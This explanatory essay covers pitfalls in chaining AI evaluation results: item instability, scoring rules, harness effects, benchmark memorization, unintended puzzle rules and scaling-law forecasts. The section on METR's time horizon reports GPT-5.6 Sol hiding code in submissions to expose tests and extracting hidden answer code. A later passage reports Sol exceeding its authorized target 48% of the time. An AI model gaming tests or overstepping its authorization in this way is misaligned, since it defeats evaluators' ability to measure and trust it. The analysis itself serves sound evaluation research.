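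Evaluators often combine several studies to reach a conclusion. Reynolds's main claim is that two inferences can each have good support even when the chain they seem to form has no support. His *projectibility audit* describes the start and end of every inference under five headings: the system tested, the cases it covers, the working conditions, the outcome measured and the period. If the end of one inference differs from the start of the next under any heading, the evaluator needs separate evidence to connect them.

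His legal example shows how easily a gap in testing can go unnoticed. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions that come with the relevant documents, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product that searches for its own documents. Neither study checks whether the product finds every important case. If it misses an important case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't do their own search, a fifth of the final memos will be defective even though both results are true.

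Something similar has happened with legal research tools. Companies advertised them as free of hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, because the tools drew on trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, tools from both companies hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Matching all five headings isn't always enough. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts, and another finds that lawyers catch 90% of the defects in drafts from the same systems. An evaluator might multiply the two results. But if lawyers never introduce new defects, the correct formula is

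P(final defect | score) = P(draft defect | score) × P(lawyer misses it | draft defect, score)

The last term depends on both the score and the defect. Reynolds imagines that high-scoring systems mostly omit important cases, an error that is hard to notice, while low-scoring ones mostly invent citations, which any reviewer can catch. The numbers below are made up to fit his description, with 100 drafts from each system.

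| System | Defective drafts | Lawyers catch | Defects left | Forecast from the 90% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Low benchmark score | 40 | 39 | 1 | 4 |

The lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%, yet the forecast ranks the two systems in the wrong order. Recording the type of defect would have revealed the problem.

A firm can avoid such a chain by testing the reviewed memos directly. Reynolds calls this *replacement*, since the firm no longer needs the benchmark to make its decision. The test doesn't confirm that the benchmark predicts defects. A single product has the same benchmark score on every request, so the score can't explain why some memos fail and others don't. To find out whether benchmark scores predict defects, the firm would have to run several different systems on the same requests, because even hundreds of memos from one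 system count as one case.

### What an average hides

A published average may also lack the information that the next inference needs. Reynolds considers a model that answers the same *N* questions before and after some change, such as the addition of irrelevant text. If δᵢ is the change in the score on question *i*, the net change and the *item instability* are

L = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N) / N

INS = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_N|) / N

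He describes three invented sets of results for 100 questions, all with a net change of zero. In the first, no score changes. In the second, 50 scores rise by 0.2 and 50 fall by 0.2, so the instability is 0.2. In the third, no score changes, but ten questions have an expected loss of 0.8 both before and after. The net change alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Reporting instability as well would identify the second, but the third would still look as safe as the first, because a serious failure that never changes doesn't affect either measure.

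This kind of cancellation occurs in real data. Zhang and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and made 32 comparisons of models on benchmarks. According to Reynolds, the median size of the net change was 0.0068, less than one percentage point, and the median instability was 0.0678, almost ten times as large. The comparisons share questions and related models, so they don't show how common the pattern is elsewhere.

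The same thing could happen under compression, so a developer who sees no change in a compressed model's score should check whether the model still fails on the same questions.

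## Deployed models: different routes to a score and forecasts for later models

The score of a commercial AI system depends on the model, the software that runs it and the rule for counting successes. Any of these may explain why one label covers different results, but only a difference in the model's own mechanism is multiple realization within the model. Evaluators need to know the cause because a developer can change the software or the scoring rule without changing the model, while the model's mechanism usually stays the same until someone retrains it.

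### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a nonprofit research group, summarizes a model's ability at software tasks as a *time horizon*. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, a 50% time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the AI system completes half the time. It does not measure how long the system can keep running. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours is

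P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 and *k* is 1, the model completes half of all four-hour tasks and a fifth of all sixteen-hour ones. A strong model completes nearly all the short tasks, so its horizon depends heavily on a small number of long ones.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Counting it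 as success gave over 270 hours, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400). METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The same attempts can give very different success rates, depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose out of 100 attempts a model solves 40 honestly, cheats on 40 and fails 20. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the attempts with cheating, the rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%, but this assumes the model would have solved the discarded tasks as often as the others. It probably wouldn't have if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. In METR's case, discarding also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

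The three horizons differ because each applies a different scoring rule to the same attempts. Under the lenient rule, a model can complete the task by writing a program or by stealing the answer, and a single model did both. This looks like multiple realization within the model, at least in its behaviour, although METR did not study its internal computation. The software may also contribute, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat.

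The strict rule doesn't remove the difficulty. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But Sol may have failed some tasks that it could have solved honestly. An employer who can prevent cheating might therefore get more from Sol than they would expect from its horizon, while one who checks only whether the tests pass might get a program that doesn't work.

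### Memory and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a bug report and the project's code, then writes a fix that must pass hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and models' exposure to the problems during training.

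Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Another problem described one bug, but its tests covered three. OpenAI chose these problems because o3 hadn't solved them reliably, so we shouldn't expect as high a fault rate in the other 362. Even if those are all sound, a model that solved every problem except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

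OpenAI checked whether three models from different companies had already seen the problems by having GPT-5 question them, changing its approach over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of at least some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a problem's ID.

The faulty tests are a problem with the scoring rule, but recall is a difference in mechanism, like that between models A and B in the arithmetic example. A model may pass by working out a fix or by remembering one. The two problems also make each other worse, because memory can supply details that the bug report leaves out. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its researchers considered almost impossible. On a problem from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask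 for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

If a model can reproduce a fix when prompted, that doesn't prove it relied on memory during the test, but OpenAI reports evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen in training. Whether a model relied on memory matters to a company that wants help with private code, because the model won't have memorized unpublished fixes.

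### One model in two harnesses

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's flagship model with two *harnesses*, the software that passes information between a model and its task. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The table gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

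| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model is the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the surrounding software. The effect of extra reasoning also depends on the harness. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the Standard harness and less than one point with the Provider Adapter.

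Changing the harness changes the mechanism of the model and harness taken together. A model that has to reconstruct a game from its notes works differently from one that keeps its earlier reasoning. In a third setup, where Astra could run code, it wrote a separate program to find its way through a maze, and searching with a program is quite unlike reasoning in text. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But the harnesses don't change the model's weights, so the two scores are not evidence of different mechanisms inside Astra. An evaluator can apply a capability label to the whole system if she says which harness it includes.

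Careless comparisons between harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a rise of about 55 points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two software changes, preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its history, were enough to triple Sol's own scores.

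### Right answers from unintended rules

In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, uses the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* to argue that AI researchers should test for other strategies that could produce the same correct answers.

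*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. In the text version, arbitrary digits stand for the colours. The researchers asked three models for both the new grid and the rule in words, then judged whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

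In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to list the digits that appear least often and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. On the text version, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, and people solved 73% of the same puzzles shown as images. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 19% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 7% of people's (9% if we leave out human rules that the researchers couldn't classify).

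If the stated rules describe how the models found their answers, the difference is in the mechanism. The rules matched the grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, whether the grids were right or wrong. This makes the rules a reasonable guide to the mechanism, but a model could still produce a grid one way and describe a different rule that fits it.

A rule that depends on the digits should fail more often when the digits change. In a preliminary test on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of similar puzzles, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "@" but left the puzzles otherwise identical. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one pair of runs and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another, so a forecast based on the usual score would have been about 14 points too high. A model that uses the intended rule might also find rows of symbols harder to read, which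 could explain the fall instead.

A single model may also solve the same problem in different ways on different attempts, as Horgan suggested a single brain could. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test cases. For 81.3% of the cases, o3's three answers were either all right or all wrong, but its three rules fell into the same category for only 54.3%. Some of this variation may come from the judges, who agreed with one another 84.8% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4, the answers were no more stable than the rules.

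Accuracy can also understate what a model has worked out. When the puzzles were shown as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. It often had trouble with details such as grid size.

### How far one right answer goes

A solver who has found the rule of a puzzle should be able to use it in more than one way. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked five newer models to write a program for the rule, recognize valid examples, invent a new one, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result. The models solved 63% to 89% of the 400 original puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests will pass all five only 59% of the time. But the rankings also changed. Models with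 similar original scores differed on the combined test, and the model with the lowest original score was not the worst at using the rules.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, kept the task the same but gave ten test grids for each of 1,600 new puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models they tested, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles and all ten in only 23%. If we pick a grid that the model solved, the chance that it also solved the other nine is therefore

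0.232 / 0.635 = 0.37

So one correct grid is weak evidence that the model has a rule that works for the whole puzzle. The failures might come from a partial rule or from mistakes in applying a complete one. A small network that the researchers trained from scratch solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles after training on three examples of each, and for 58.3% after training on 24. At least in that network, many of the failures seem to have come from learning only part of the rule.

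Mondorf and colleagues also found that both Qwen and the small network tend to group puzzles internally by the operation they require, such as recolouring or moving an object. Yet the small network solved only 17.6% of the grids when given three examples per puzzle, so models can organize puzzles similarly without solving them equally well. The researchers have not altered these groupings to test whether the models rely on them.

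### Extrapolating a score and predicting behaviour

Forecasters often ask what score next year's best model will reach. Someone who plans to use that model also needs to know what a model with that score will do. Past trends help much more with the first question than with the second.

The trends have been fairly regular. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time of the horizon since 2024 at 89 days. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on a single scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. According to its September 2026 figures, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September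 2024.

Small differences in a growth rate have large effects on a forecast. If the horizon is now *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

A 12-hour time horizon would grow to 96 hours in a year if it doubled every four months, and to about 206 hours if it doubled every 89 days. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it will need longer ones to check such a forecast.

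The trend also depends on the benchmark. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, or one point a month. On SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, OpenAI reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about seven points a month. Both benchmarks test whether models can change real software projects, but SWE-bench Verified had less room for improvement and many faulty tests. OpenAI has since audited SWE-Bench Pro too.

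Even a correct forecast of a later model's score may not predict its behaviour. A forecast that a model would have a horizon of around 11 hours by the middle of 2026 would have been right about GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual rule, but it would not have predicted how often Sol cheated. The next generation may behave differently again. In an OpenAI test of whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible, Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, both without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. This is one test by OpenAI of its own models, and a test with other tasks could rank the two differently.

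METR found no robust horizon for Sol, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. That is a reasonable use of a trend, but because the conclusion relies on the trend, it can't also count as new evidence that the trend continued.

### From small models to large ones

Developers would like to predict how a large model will do on particular tasks before they pay to train it. Larger models trained on more data reliably get better at predicting text, and these regularities are known as *scaling laws*. *Downstream* scaling laws try to go a step further and predict scores on tasks such as answering questions. A common form is

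y = a × e^(cx) + b

Here *y* is the task score, *x* measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers that researchers fit to small models. If *a* is −5, *b* is 90 and *c* is 1, lowering *x* from 2.0 to 1.5 raises the score from 53% to 68%, and the formula predicts 76% for a larger model that reaches 1.0.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores rose and then fell, got worse as models improved at predicting text, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

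A regular trend in one experiment may also disappear in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. On a test of common sense, scores followed a clean curve in one study but went up and down in the other, although the studies shared some training data. Differences in model design, question wording or the number of answer choices could explain this. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend was hidden in one study because its models were too similar in how well they predicted text, but it appeared across the other study's wider range.

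Models can reach the same value of *x* in different ways. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier findings that models of different sizes tend to do equally well on a task if they are equally good at predicting text. But equal values of *x* don't guarantee equal task scores when the models learned from different data. On one reading test, researchers reached different conclusions about which of two training collections seemed better, depending on whether they measured *x* on ordinary text or on computer code.

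Lourie and colleagues reanalysed existing experiments, and they allow that better methods could make downstream forecasts reliable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a fixed formula with a method that uses more information about each model, but it still describes reliable prediction of downstream scores as a challenge. For now, a developer should check that a task's scores have followed a curve in her own experiments before extending that curve to a larger model. Even then, she won't know whether the larger model will reach the forecast score in the same way as the small ones.

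### When the mixture changes

In Sober's formula, the success rate of models with a given label depends on the mix of mechanisms among them. Suppose that A-types succeed on a new task 90% of the time and B-types 20% of the time. If 80% of this year's labelled models are A-types, the expected success rate is 76%, and an evaluator might adopt the rule that models with the label succeed about three times in four. If only 30% of the next generation's labelled models are A-types, the expected rate falls to 41%, and her rule will overestimate how often they succeed.

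She may not be able to tell from the trend in scores that her forecast will fail. The average score on the original test might rise from 96% to 97% over the same period, as forecasters expected, because the new B-types have memorized more of its problems. Her forecast for the new task would still be wrong by 35 points.

The same formula applies to a single model that uses more than one route. About 73% of o3's correct answers on ConceptARC came with the intended rule. If, to use invented figures, intended rules carried over to a changed puzzle 90% of the time and other rules 20% of the time, we would expect o3 to solve 71% of the changed versions of puzzles it had solved. We would expect 55% for a successor with the same accuracy but with intended rules behind only half of its correct answers.

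An evaluator who can tell the types apart can make better forecasts by keeping a separate success rate for each and recalculating the average whenever the mixture changes. This works only if the rates stay the same and no new type appears. If the next generation is 30% A-types, 50% B-types and 20% models that work in some third way, the known types contribute 37 percentage points to the average. The unknown type could add anything from 0 to 20, so the forecast is 37% to 57%.

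A small sample of models is enough to detect a large change in the mixture. If 80% of the new generation were still A-types, the chance of finding three or fewer among ten randomly chosen models would be less than one in a thousand. But the models have to be independent draws, because ten versions of one base model would be weak evidence about the rest of the generation.
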